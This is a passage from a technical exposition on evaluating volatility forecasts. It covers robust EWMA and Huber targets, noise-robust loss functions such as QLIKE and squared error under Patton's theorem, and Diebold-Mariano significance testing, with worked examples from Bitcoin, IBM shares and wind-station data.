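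Their theory also takes the variances as given and assumes independent returns, which excludes GARCH, where today's residual changes tomorrow's variance. Under GARCH, a large surprise raises the forward EWMA directly and again through the higher variances that follow, so the target is noisier than its effective sample size implies.

### Limiting the influence of extreme days

Heavy tails are a problem for any average of squared residuals. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent in one day in March 2020. Neighbouring forward averages share most of their data, so one such day raises the target for fifteen forecast dates. The plain forward EWMA peaked that month at a variance of 0.016, or a daily standard deviation of 12.6 percent.

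Wang, An and Zhu therefore replace the average with a Huber estimate, named after the statistician Peter Huber. An ordinary average is the value at which the deviations above and below cancel. A Huber estimate balances them in the same way but limits how much any one deviation counts. Take squared residuals of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 25 with equal weights. Their average is 5.7. If no deviation may count for more than 3, the balance point θ satisfies

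(0.5 − θ) + (0.8 − θ) + (1.0 − θ) + (1.2 − θ) + 3 = 0,

which gives θ = 1.63.

In the forward version, each squared residual has a limit of τ divided by its weight, so the days with the most weight have the tightest limits and no day can contribute more than τ to the balance. A second equation sets τ from the spread of the data in the window, and a computer alternates between the two equations until both hold.

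Squared residuals have a long tail only on the high side, so limiting their influence lowers the target on average. Averaging over more test days reduces the influence of a single extreme day but not this bias. Wang, An and Zhu therefore multiply the limit by √(T/n), where T is the number of test days and n is the effective sample size of the window, so in a long test the Huber target approaches the plain forward EWMA.

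In the longer Bitcoin comparison, which covered 691 days, the Huber target was still about a quarter lower than the plain forward target, as measured by the average ratio of target to forecast. For an ordinary EWMA forecast with a 14-day half-life, the ratio was 1.67 with the plain target and 1.29 with the Huber target. For a forecast that itself used Huber's method, the ratios were 2.82 and 2.14. If the extreme days were a genuine part of Bitcoin's variance, much of the difference between the two targets is bias.

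Wang, An and Zhu caution that a target with a subjectively chosen limit on extreme days could favour forecasts with a similar limit. Switching from the plain to the Huber target lowered the QLIKE of the ordinary forecast by 27 percent and that of the Huber forecast by 39 percent. The ordinary forecast stayed ahead, but the gap narrowed from 0.55 to 0.25. Reporting results for both targets would show whether a ranking depends on the limit.

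### Using a backward EWMA to check the level

A backward EWMA is still useful for checking whether forecasts have the right level over months. If the variance settles at a new level, the EWMA moves about 98 percent of the way there within 60 days, on average. A forecast that stays at half the EWMA for a whole season is almost certainly too low, because a single noisy day cannot create or hide a difference that lasts that long.

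In the GARCH comparison, the EWMA target correctly ranked the long-run average last, because that forecast ignores every lasting rise and fall in the variance. But it failed to separate the true variance from a smoothed copy of the past, which are usually at similar levels and differ mainly in how fast they react. An evaluator can plot forecasts against the EWMA to see when a model's level drifted, but should rank the models against a target that starts on the forecast day.

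## Choosing a loss function that keeps the ranking under noise

A target that starts on the forecast day can be right on average but very noisy. Whether the noise changes the ranking depends on the loss function. Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, showed that an evaluator who uses squared returns in place of the variance can pick an inferior model as the best, with a probability that tends to one as the sample grows. They documented the problem in simulations and an empirical application.

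Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, the residuals are normal, and the evaluator compares the correct forecast of 1 with a forecast of 0.5. Under squared log error, the wrong forecast scores better on 60 percent of single days. It has the better average score in about 90 percent of ten-day tests and more than 99 percent of fifty-day tests. Under squared error, the correct forecast becomes more likely to score better as the test gets longer.

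### Hansen and Lunde's condition

Hansen and Lunde showed that a loss function gives the right ranking with any conditionally unbiased proxy if its second derivative with respect to the proxy does not depend on the forecast.

| Loss | Second derivative in h̃ | Depends on ĥ? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (h̃ − ĥ)² | 2 | No |
| QLIKE, h̃/ĥ − log(h̃/ĥ) − 1 | 1/h̃² | No |
| Squared log error, (log h̃ − log ĥ)² | 2(1 + log ĥ − log h̃)/h̃² | Yes |

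The condition works because if the losses of two forecasts have the same second derivative in h̃, their difference has a second derivative of zero. The difference is therefore linear, u + v·h̃, where u and v depend only on the two forecasts. The forecasters commit before the day begins, so the expected difference is u + v·E[h̃]. For a conditionally unbiased proxy, this equals u + v·h, the difference that the true variance would have given.

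For squared log error the difference between two forecasts is

(log ĥ₁)² − (log ĥ₂)² − 2(log ĥ₁ − log ĥ₂)·log h̃.

The difference between two forecasts' squared log errors is linear in log h̃, not in the proxy h̃ itself. If a noisy proxy has mean h, the true variance, then the mean of its log is below log h. Re-centring corrects this bias by shifting log h̃ so that its mean is log h.

Hansen and Lunde also showed that noise can change the ranking by R² in regressions of log h̃ on log ĥ. If the innovations are independent of the past, the noise lowers every model's R² by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the shape of the innovation distribution varies over time.

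### Patton's theorem

Patton found every loss that keeps the ranking. He calls a loss robust if expected loss puts any two forecasts in the same order with any conditionally unbiased proxy as with the true variance. For smooth losses with a unique minimum where the forecast equals the target, this holds if and only if the loss has the form

L(h̃, ĥ) = C̃(ĥ) + B(h̃) + C(ĥ)·(h̃ − ĥ).

Here C is a strictly decreasing function, C̃ is an antiderivative of C, and B depends only on the proxy. Setting C(ĥ) = −2ĥ and B(h̃) = h̃² gives squared error. Setting C(ĥ) = 1/ĥ and B(h̃) = −log h̃ gives QLIKE.

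Because C decreases, the graph of C̃ bends downwards, so the tangent at ĥ lies above the curve everywhere else. If B = −C̃, the loss is the height of the tangent above the curve at h̃. Statisticians call losses of this form Bregman losses. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* derives the same class from the stricter requirement that noise preserve the size of the average difference in loss as well as its sign.

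The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is C′(ĥ)·(h̃ − ĥ), which averages C′(ĥ)·(h − ĥ). Since C′ is negative, expected loss falls until the forecast reaches the true variance h, where it is lowest, and then rises. If B = −C̃, a forecast's expected loss is L(h, ĥ), the loss it would have if h were visible, plus the expected loss of the true variance, so the noise raises every forecast's expected loss by the same amount.

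Patton's proof links three statements in a circle:

- *If the loss has this form, it is robust.* Its second derivative in the proxy is B″(h̃), which meets Hansen and Lunde's condition.
- *If the loss is robust, the true variance is the best forecast against any unbiased proxy.* An evaluator who could see h would find h itself the best forecast. A robust loss keeps that order, so no forecast can beat h against the proxy either.
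- *If the true variance is always the best forecast, the loss has this form.* Write the slope as c(h̃, ĥ)·(h̃ − ĥ), where c could so far depend on both the proxy and the forecast. At ĥ = h the expected slope must be zero for every unbiased proxy, and this is possible only if c does not depend on h̃. The slope is then c(ĥ)·(h̃ − ĥ), and integrating it over ĥ gives the formula.

The last step is the hard one, and a proxy with only two values makes it plausible. Let the proxy lie s below ĥ with probability t/(s + t) and t above ĥ with probability s/(s + t), so that it averages ĥ. The expected slope is then st/(s + t) times the gap between c at the upper value and c at the lower one. For the slope to be zero, c must be equal at the two values, and s and t could have been any distances. (Patton works with continuous distributions and uses a generalised Farkas lemma for this step.)

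The slope also shows how little choice remains if the evaluator wants a simple loss. If the loss depends only on the difference h̃ − ĥ, so does its slope. Then C′ must be constant, and the loss is squared error or a multiple of it. If the loss depends only on the ratio h̃/ĥ, C′ must be proportional to −1/ĥ², which gives QLIKE. Since the log error x = log ĥ − log h̃ is a function of the ratio, QLIKE is the only smooth log-scale score that is noise-robust. Written in terms of x, it is

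e⁻ˣ + x − 1,

where RMSFE uses x². MAFE uses |x|, which is not smooth, but it fails too because its best forecast is the median of the proxy.

Between squared error and QLIKE lies a family with one parameter, p, whose slope is ĥᵖ·(ĥ − h̃). The loss itself is

(h̃ᵖ⁺² − ĥᵖ⁺²)/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] − ĥᵖ⁺¹·(h̃ − ĥ)/(p + 1).

Setting p = 0 gives half the squared error. The formula is undefined at p = −2, where the loss is QLIKE, and at p = −1, where it is ĥ − h̃ + h̃·log(h̃/ĥ). Negative values of p penalise low forecasts more than high forecasts that miss by the same amount, and positive values do the reverse.

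Patton showed that these are the only noise-robust losses that are homogeneous, meaning that a change of units multiplies every loss by the same factor. With other robust losses, a change of units can reverse the order of two wrong forecasts. In his example, C′(ĥ) = −log(1 + ĥ), the true variance is 1, and the forecasts are 1/3 and 3/2. The lower forecast has the smaller expected loss, by 0.0087. If the true variance and both forecasts are doubled, the higher forecast has the smaller expected loss, by 0.0061.

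### Constant forecasts under noise-robust losses

The table gives the expected losses of the four constant forecasts of a variance of 1, scored against the squared residual when the innovations are normal. The results differ from those under RMSFE, where the forecast of 0.1 scored better than the true value.

| Forecast | Squared error | Loss with p = −1 | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
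| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.04 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 2.81 | 2.13 | 7.97 |

The squared-error entries are 2 + (1 − ĥ)², and the QLIKE entries are 1.27 + 1/ĥ + log ĥ − 1. With realised variance from 78 returns, the noise term in QLIKE would fall from 1.27 to about 0.013, but the differences between the forecasts' scores would stay the same.

The correct forecast comes first in every column, but each column puts the three wrong forecasts in a different order. The straight-line property explains both facts. When two forecasts are constant, a noise-robust comparison depends only on whether the average proxy lies above or below a cut-off somewhere between them. Squared error puts the cut-off halfway. QLIKE puts it at

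ĥ₁·ĥ₂·log(ĥ₂/ĥ₁)/(ĥ₂ − ĥ₁).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 2, the average proxy value below which the lower forecast ranks ahead is 1.25 under squared error and 0.92 under QLIKE. The proxy averages 1, so squared error ranks 0.5 ahead and QLIKE ranks 2 ahead. If one of the two forecasts is correct, the average proxy converges to that forecast, so any loss function with a cut-off between them ranks the correct one ahead.

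### Squared error and QLIKE in use

Both losses are sensitive to extreme days. To keep the ranking under noise, the difference between two forecasts' losses must be linear in the proxy, so it has no upper limit. Patton warns that the losses he calls "robust" are generally not robust to outliers.

Suppose the squared residual is 100 on a day when the two variance forecasts are 1 and 2. The higher forecast's loss is lower by 197 under squared error and by 49 under QLIKE. QLIKE also gives smaller differences in loss on ordinary days. If the true variance is 1, the correct forecast takes about 197 ordinary days to make up the deficit under squared error and about 255 under QLIKE.

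QLIKE does better when the extreme day falls in a period for which the models already forecast high variance. With forecasts of 25 and 50 and the same squared residual of 100, the higher forecast's loss is lower by 3,125 under squared error but by only 1.3 under QLIKE.

Squared error depends on the level of the variance. Suppose a year has 240 calm days, when the variance is 1, and ten turbulent days, when it is 25. Model A forecasts 20 percent too high on the calm days and perfectly on the turbulent ones. Model B does the reverse. Beyond what a perfect forecast would score, squared error totals 9.6 for A and 250 for B, while QLIKE totals 3.8 for A and 0.16 for B, so the two losses rank the models in opposite order. A bank whose capital is at risk on the ten turbulent days may prefer squared error. Someone comparing models across many shares or weather stations will usually want QLIKE, because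 under squared error the most volatile series decide the result.

QLIKE also penalizes low forecasts much more than high ones. A forecast of half the true variance adds 0.31 to the expected score, and a forecast of twice the true variance adds 0.19. For errors of a factor of ten, the penalties are 6.7 and 1.4. This suits a risk manager, who would set aside too small a reserve if the variance were understated, but it also makes QLIKE sensitive to occasional forecasts near zero. One forecast of 0.001 when the variance is 1 adds about 992 to that day's expected loss, or 4.0 to the average over 250 days. The same mistake adds less than 1 to the day's squared error. An evaluator who uses QLIKE should therefore inspect the lowest forecasts and report any floor placed under them.

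Zero returns, which make log scores infinite, are easier to handle. QLIKE is also infinite at h̃ = 0, but only because of the term −log h̃, which does not involve the forecast. Patton leaves that term out and writes QLIKE as

log ĥ + h̃/ĥ.

This version ranks the forecasts identically and stays finite. With h̃ = ε², it is minus twice the log of the normal density, apart from a constant, so fitting a GARCH model by normal likelihood already minimises it on the training data. The ranking property does not require normal residuals.

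For small errors, QLIKE measured against the true variance is roughly half the squared log error, so it comes close to what users of log scores are trying to measure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Forecast Evaluation with High-Frequency Proxies* that it behaves like a squared proportional error near the truth. The earlier forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 1.65 in either direction adds 0.128 to expected QLIKE, compared with 0.125 for half the squared log error. Noise in an unbiased proxy does not change the 0.128. In simulations, Patton and Sheppard found that QLIKE had the most power among noise-robust losses to detect differences between forecasts.

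### Objections to noise-robust losses

Given two wrong forecasts, QLIKE often favours the one that is too high, which is a common complaint about it. For example, a forecast of half the true variance scores about the same as one of 2.46 times the true variance. But the true variance scores better than both, and a forecaster who is unsure of the variance gains nothing by forecasting above its mean. If the true variance h is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the best forecast under both QLIKE and squared error is the mean, 1.25.

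The complaint is stronger when a model makes random errors that its forecaster does not correct. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 1.65 in either direction could lower expected QLIKE by multiplying every forecast by 1.13. Under squared error, the best multiplier is 0.73. So shifting the level of noisy forecasts can improve their expected score under both losses, but the best shift is upward under QLIKE and downward, by a larger factor, under squared error.

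In *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) challenge using only noise-robust losses and show that two such losses can produce completely contradictory rankings. The calm and turbulent days above are one example, and in Patton's own comparison of two forecasts for IBM shares, squared error and QLIKE ranked the forecasts in opposite orders.

Two losses can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees only that each loss ranks the models in the same order with the proxy as with the true variance, h. Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2009), in *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models*, distinguish this property, consistency, from invariance, which means that different losses produce the same ranking. Losses that rank imperfect forecasts differently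 would usually do so even if h were observed, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter more.

The intended use of a forecast can settle how to evaluate it. Pollok forecast realised variance for the firms in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019 and found it hard to beat the benchmark models clearly by traditional measures. Yet some alternative forecasts led to economically significant gains in option portfolio returns. An options trader would learn more from those returns than from choosing between squared error and QLIKE.

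Reschenhofer and colleagues instead propose losses derived from likelihoods, using a t distribution for daily data and an F distribution for high-frequency data. These losses are not exactly robust to proxy noise, but they are much more resistant to outliers. On the day with a squared residual of 100 and forecasts of 1 and 2, the higher forecast's loss is lower by 3.9 under minus twice the log-likelihood of a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, compared with 49 under QLIKE.

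The drawback is that the evaluator has to know how fat the tails are. The same t likelihood, which assumes six degrees of freedom, gives the best score to the true variance if the innovations do have six degrees of freedom. If they are normal, the best-scoring forecast is about 15 percent too high, and if they have three degrees of freedom, it is 32 percent too low. *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (Livieri and Palmari, 2026) reports a similar shift for models that update their variance estimate with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome. When the innovations have three degrees of freedom, a version built on six produces estimates of about 63 percent of the true variance. These errors are smaller than those of RMSFE against squared residuals, but more data will not remove them. A t likelihood is a sensible second score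 when a few days dominate QLIKE, provided the evaluator tries more than one value for the degrees of freedom.

The most serious objection is that the proxy may be biased. Li and Patton note that the results of Hansen and Lunde and of Patton rest on conditionally unbiased proxies, and Li and colleagues add that such assumptions can be hard to validate, particularly when the proxy has a finite-sample bias. Under a noise-robust loss, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the proxy's conditional mean, even when that differs from the true variance. If bid-ask bounce raises the average of realised variance to 1.39 when h is 1, both QLIKE and squared error rank a forecast of 1.3 ahead of the true value. If the proxy is 0.8h every day because it omits overnight returns, forecasts that are 20 percent too low score best under both losses.

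Li and colleagues use the sampling distribution of the proxy's error to construct a range of plausible values for the true variance, and they accept a forecast if it falls inside. The method needs only one period, so they could evaluate forecasts for the chip designer Arm Holdings on its first day of trading in September 2023. Researchers can compare models by how often their forecasts are accepted. Absolute error, squared error and QLIKE all lead to the same range when each proxy uses many intraday returns, so the choice of loss no longer matters. A lasting bias in the proxy would still shift the range.

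### Which loss for which proxy

| Proxy | Loss | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | QLIKE, as log ĥ + ε²/ĥ | Fix one mean model for all forecasts |
| Adjusted squared range | QLIKE | Compare its average with that of squared returns |
| Realised variance, trading hours only | QLIKE | Add the squared overnight return |
| Realised variance, full day | QLIKE, with log error as a possible supplement | Check for bias from bid-ask bounce |
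| Backward-looking moving average | None | Replace the target |

Squared error can replace QLIKE in any of the first four rows if large errors in turbulent periods matter far more to the user than equal percentage errors in calm ones. Reporting both takes little extra work, and if they rank the models differently, the models fail in different places. Someone who needs standard deviations can square the forecasts and score them as variances. Scoring standard deviations directly against a noisy proxy brings the bias back. No choice of loss avoids it, because only forecasts of a mean allow exactly robust losses, as Holzmann and Klar report in their work on proxies.

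Log error is defensible when the proxy is accurate enough that its bias is small compared with the differences between the models. Laurent and colleagues reached this conclusion in simulations with several assets, where losses that fail the theoretical condition still ranked models correctly if the proxy was accurate enough. More similar models required a more accurate proxy. In their comparison of 16 GARCH models for three exchange rates, using such a loss with a poor proxy ranked inferior models above better ones.

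Even with frequent intraday data, squared log error can favor a forecast well below the expected variance. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations with 78 returns a day, the forecast with the best squared log error was 98 percent of the expected variance under two standard models of price movements, but 41 percent under a model with two volatility factors, which produces sudden jump-like moves. Under all three models, the forecasts with the best squared error and the best QLIKE equaled the expected variance.

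More precise measurement would not have helped much, since the figure was already 37 percent with only 13 returns. The day's actual variance was hard to predict and had a long right tail, so its geometric mean was far below its mean. If the log of the day's variance is normal given the past, with a standard deviation of 0.5, squared log error favours a forecast 12 percent too low even when that variance is measured perfectly. If a model leads on log error but its average of h̃/ĥ is well above 1, its lead may come from forecasting too low.

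The other good reason to use log error is that the user's losses rise with the squared log gap between the forecast and the variance that then occurs. This is much harder to argue with squared residuals, because the user would have to lose most on days when the price barely moves. With intraday data, Reschenhofer and colleagues also accept squared error on log realised variance, because taking logs makes its distribution approximately normal.

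## Testing whether a difference in scores is more than noise

A noise-robust loss gives the better forecast the lower expected score, but an evaluator sees only an average over a few hundred or a few thousand days, and the worse forecast can have the lower average by chance. A significance test compares the difference between the two average scores with the differences that chance alone would produce.

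### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. It needs two forecasts, A and B, for the same days, scored with the same loss against the same proxy.

1. For each day, subtract B's loss from A's to get the loss difference dₜ.
2. Average the differences over the T days to get d̄. A positive average favours B.
3. Estimate the long-run variance of the differences, τ² = γ₀ + 2·(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + … + w_Jγ_J). Here γ₀ is their ordinary variance, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart, and the weights w usually shrink as j grows.
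4. Divide the average by its standard error, τ/√T. The statistic is √T · d̄/τ.

If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, the statistic is approximately standard normal in a long test. Values beyond ±1.96 then occur 5 percent of the time.

The covariances matter because a model that forecasts too high today often does so again tomorrow. Suppose 500 daily differences average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. If they are uncorrelated, the statistic is 2.24. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the long-run variance is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 times the ordinary variance. The statistic then falls to 1.64, which is no longer significant.

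Researchers disagree about how many lags to include. Patton and Sheppard use the cube root of T, rounded up, which is seven lags for 250 days. Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, count only the covariance between neighbouring days. Reporting the statistic for several lag lengths shows whether the result depends on the choice.

Very large returns can also make the normal approximation inaccurate. With squared returns as the proxy, a test based on squared error requires returns raised to a power slightly above eight to have a finite average. Student's t returns with six degrees of freedom fail this requirement. Patton and Sheppard therefore doubt that such tests are reliable in many realistic cases.

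With more than two models, testing every pair produces false alarms. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and about two of those would look significantly different at the 5 percent level. The model confidence set, developed by Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason, avoids this by testing all the models together. If the test rejects equal expected loss, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the models that remain include the best one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The set is large when the data are uninformative, so a model may remain only because the proxy was too noisy for the test to exclude it.

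### Significant results for the wrong forecast

The test asks whether a difference in expected loss is real, and under a distorted loss the wrong forecast really does have the lower expected loss. Take a true variance of 1, normal innovations, and forecasts of 1 and 0.5 scored by squared log error against the squared residual. The daily difference averages 1.28 in favour of the wrong forecast and has a standard deviation of 3.08. After 250 days the expected statistic is

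√250 × 1.28/3.08 = 6.6,

far beyond any usual threshold. Even the forecast of 0.1 becomes significantly "better" than the truth after about 1,340 days.

Equally bad forecasts can also look significantly different. If the true variance is 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 2 are both wrong by a factor of two, so their squared log errors are equal. When the squared residual is used in place of the true variance, the expected test statistic after 250 days is 9.0 in favour of 0.5.

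*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, by Yannick Hoga and Timo Dimitriadis, reports simulations in which tests using a loss that was not noise-robust produced false alarms and were less likely to detect some real differences. Both problems grew worse as the sample grew. A small p-value for a difference in log-scale scores therefore does not rule out distortion from the noisy proxy.

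### How many days a test needs

Re-centring removes this distortion but leaves the noise. Let η be the noise in the re-centred log proxy, with mean 0 and variance s², independent from day to day. An exact forecast has a log error of −η, and a forecast that is off by b has a log error of b − η. The difference between their squared errors is

(b − η)² − η² = b² − 2bη.

Its mean is b² and its standard deviation is 2bs, so the expected statistic after T days is b√T/(2s). Setting this equal to 1.96 gives

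T = 4 × 1.96² × s²/b², or about 15.4·s²/b².

For b = 0.1, an error of about 10 percent in the variance, the number of days is 1,537·s². The last column gives the same calculation for QLIKE when the second forecast is too high by 0.1 in logs. The daily difference in QLIKE then has mean b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ, and its standard deviation is (1 − e⁻ᵇ) times that of h̃/h.

| Proxy | s² | Days, re-centred squared log error | Days, QLIKE |
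|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual, normal z | 4.93 | 7,600 | 3,000 |
| Squared residual, t with 6 degrees of freedom | 5.33 | 8,200 | 7,400 |
| Realised variance, m = 13 | 0.166 | 260 | 230 |
| Realised variance, m = 78 | 0.026 | 40 | 40 |

The evaluator needs 30 years of trading days with squared residuals and the log score, but only two months with five-minute returns. Both figures are low estimates, because a test with an expected statistic of 1.96 misses the difference half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes about twice as many days. Larger errors take far fewer days to detect, about 300 for a forecast off by 0.5 when it is scored against squared residuals.

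Subtracting the two forecasts' losses day by day greatly reduces the amount of data the test needs, because both losses contain the same η², which cancels. Against squared residuals, each forecast's squared log error has a standard deviation of about 12, but the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.44. Overlapping confidence intervals around the two separate scores are therefore not evidence that the forecasts are equally good.

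QLIKE needs fewer days than the log score here because near-zero residuals hardly affect it. Its advantage over squared error appears when the variance changes. If the variance is constant, squared error needs about 2,800 days to detect the forecast that is too high by 0.1. If each year instead has 240 days with a variance of 1 and ten days with a variance of 25, squared error needs about 65,000 days, while QLIKE still needs 3,000. Squared error needs so many because those ten days supply nearly all of the difference and the noise.

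### Better proxies in theory and simulation

Holzmann and Klar prove that a less noisy proxy makes loss differences less variable. Under a noise-robust loss the difference is linear in the proxy, with a slope that depends only on the forecasts, so its variance has two parts:

Var(d) = E[slope² · Var(h̃ | past)] + Var(E[d | past]).

The first part comes from noise in the proxy, so a more precise proxy reduces it. The second comes from real changes in which forecast is better, and it is the same for every conditionally unbiased proxy. In the sample-size calculation the second part was zero because the wrong forecast had the same log error every day. In real comparisons it is not zero, so intraday data helps less than that calculation suggests.

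Holzmann and Klar illustrate the gain with one simulated GARCH(1,1) series. They re-estimate GARCH(1,1) and three ARCH models on a moving window of 500 days and make 1,000 forecasts. The ARCH models use only the latest one, two or seven squared residuals and have no carry-over term. The table gives the test statistics, and positive values favour GARCH(1,1).

| GARCH(1,1) against | Squared error, squared returns | Squared error, 5-minute realised variance | QLIKE, 5-minute realised variance |
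|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH(1) | 0.79 | 3.98 | 5.59 |
| ARCH(2) | 1.01 | 3.92 | 5.52 |
| ARCH(7) | 0.98 | 3.51 | 4.39 |

Using squared error against squared returns, four years of forecasts were not enough to distinguish the model that generated the data from one that uses only one day of past data. Averages over 500 simulated series showed the same pattern. Realised variance helped less when intraday returns were skewed and fat-tailed, because their kurtosis was 270, compared with 5.7 for the daily return.

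The gain from a better proxy was less consistent on real prices. Holzmann and Klar compared five models on about three and a half years of hourly data for Bitcoin, Ethereum and Ripple, using the sum of 24 squared hourly returns as the better proxy. Under QLIKE, this proxy separated the models much more clearly than squared daily returns did, but under squared error it made little difference for Bitcoin. QLIKE gave more powerful tests than squared error for Bitcoin and Ethereum but less powerful ones for Ripple. Holzmann and Klar knew of no theorem that would explain QLIKE's usual advantage, though the example with ten turbulent days shows one way it can arise.

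Hoga and Dimitriadis study the stricter hypothesis that the expected loss difference is zero given what the evaluator knew beforehand, as well as on average. If a model does better than its rival in calm periods and worse in turbulent ones, the two may tie overall and the test may still reject this hypothesis. With noise-robust losses, a more precise proxy raises the test's power, up to the level it would have if the evaluator could observe the conditional mean itself.

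Their application uses American economic growth, which statisticians also measure with error. Professional forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, so the right answer is fairly clear beforehand. The evidence favoring the one-quarter forecasts was stronger when they replaced the usual spending-based growth figure with a more precise one that also uses income data.

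Patton and Sheppard compared the noise-robust losses in a simulation where returns followed the GARCH(1,1) process from the earlier examples. One forecast was the true variance multiplied by a random error with a standard deviation of 6 percent. The other had a similar random error and the right long-run variance, but its response to shocks died out too quickly or too slowly. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four combinations of proxy and test length that they plotted. Power fell markedly for losses that put more weight on turbulent days. With squared returns as the proxy, average power stayed below 30 percent even after 1,000 days. The simulated returns were normal given the past, and Patton and Sheppard expect fat tails to hurt squared error further.

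They also simulated a test of a single forecast, which regresses the proxy on the forecast and checks for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The test had about as much power with 100 days of half-hour realised variance as with 1,000 days of squared returns. In samples of 100 days, the ordinary version of the test should have rejected a perfect forecast 5 percent of the time, but it did so 23 percent of the time with squared returns and 9 percent with half-hour realised variance.

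### RiskMetrics against a 60-day average

Patton used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare two variance forecasts for IBM shares over 2,500 days from 1994 to 2003. One forecast was the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and the other was the RiskMetrics average with a decay factor of 0.94. Patton scored both with losses from the noise-robust family with parameter p. A positive test statistic favours RiskMetrics.

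| Loss | Squared return | 65-minute returns | 15-minute returns | 5-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −1.58 | −1.66 | −1.30 | −1.35 |
| Squared error (p = 0) | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| p = −1 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.65 | −1.55 |
| QLIKE (p = −2) | 1.94 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| p = −5 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 0.65 |

(The −1.55 in the third row may have the wrong sign, since the other three proxies give positive values.)

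The forecasts differ significantly at the 5 percent level only under QLIKE with intraday proxies. The 60-day average does slightly better on squared error, but the test statistics are so close to zero that this does not seriously conflict with the QLIKE result.

The QLIKE result is moderate evidence for RiskMetrics. An evaluator who had chosen QLIKE in advance could use the usual critical value of 1.96. Someone who tried five losses and reported the significant one should use about 2.58 instead, and only the 15-minute statistic meets that threshold. The intraday proxies also raised the QLIKE statistic by at most 41 percent, far less than in the simulated example. One likely reason is that which forecast is better changes over time, and this adds variation that no proxy can remove.

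### The chance of a false ranking

In *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, Wang, An and Zhu ask how often a finite test ranks two forecasts wrongly. If the true variance is h, a forecast that is 20 percent too low has a smaller squared error than the exact forecast on any day when the proxy is below 0.9h, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

With normal returns, a squared residual falls below 0.9h on 66 percent of days. If the variance is constant, the average squared residual over 250 days still has a 13 percent chance of falling below 0.9h. For realised variance computed from 78 returns a day, the chance is 28 percent on a single day but only about 0.2 percent for a 20-day average.

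Wang, An and Zhu extend the argument to averages over T days for three targets that limit extreme returns: the day's squared return with a cap, a forward EWMA of capped squared returns, and the Huber version of the forward EWMA. Apart from the bias caused by changing variances, their bounds on the error in the comparison shrink roughly in proportion to √(log T/T). The bounds depend on unknown fourth moments, so an evaluator cannot use them to calculate the probability of a false ranking in a particular data set. They also do not cover the plain forward EWMA, which averages squared returns from the forecast day onwards without a cap.

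Using a forward average as the proxy adds little power to the test, even though it is less noisy than the squared residual on each day. When two forecasts are constant, their average loss difference under a noise-robust loss depends on the proxy only through its average. Over a long test, the forward EWMA and the squared residual have nearly the same average, with nearly the same sampling error. Smoothing lowers the variance of each daily loss difference but raises the correlation between days, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the EWMA has an effective sample of 12.75 days, a standard error that ignores this correlation is too small by a factor of √12.75, or about 3.6, which turns an insignificant test statistic of 1 into 3.6.

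The correlation matters for the paper's Bitcoin comparison, in which consecutive 15-day targets share 14 days. The table compares an ordinary EWMA forecast with one that limits extreme days by Huber's method. Both have a 14-day half-life and are scored against the plain forward EWMA over 691 days. For the rescaled columns, Wang, An and Zhu multiply each forecast by the constant that gives it the best score over the test period.

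| Forecast | Squared error (millionths) | Rescaled | QLIKE | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EWMA | 4.12 | 3.37 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Huber | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 0.57 |

Before rescaling, the Huber forecast wins under squared error and loses under QLIKE. After rescaling, it wins under both, so it seems to follow changes in the variance better, but its original level is too low to do well under QLIKE. A trader could not have known the best multipliers until the test was over. The comparison also has no standard errors, so the narrow leads after rescaling may be luck.

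In rolling 180-day windows, the Huber forecast usually scored better under squared error, and the ordinary forecast usually scored better under QLIKE. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks on a chart, because consecutive windows share 179 days and the whole sample contains fewer than four non-overlapping windows.

### Many series on the same days

Studies of networks collect many errors by scoring many stations or shares at once. The Italian wind study, for example, has 51,465 errors for each model. These don't fully solve the shortage of data, because they are not independent. A storm reaches many stations on the same day, and a market crash hits most shares together, so a model that forecasts that day badly scores worse on many of them at once.

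If each day's loss differences have the same variance for all N series and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With the wind study's 141 stations and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 43. A test that treats the stations as independent then has a standard error 6.6 times too small, so it gives a statistic of 6.6 when the correct value is 1. The study's 51,465 errors give about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard error 2.8 times too small.

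Each additional station adds less information than the last. With ρ = 0.3, however many stations there are, they provide no more information per day than 3.3 independent stations would.

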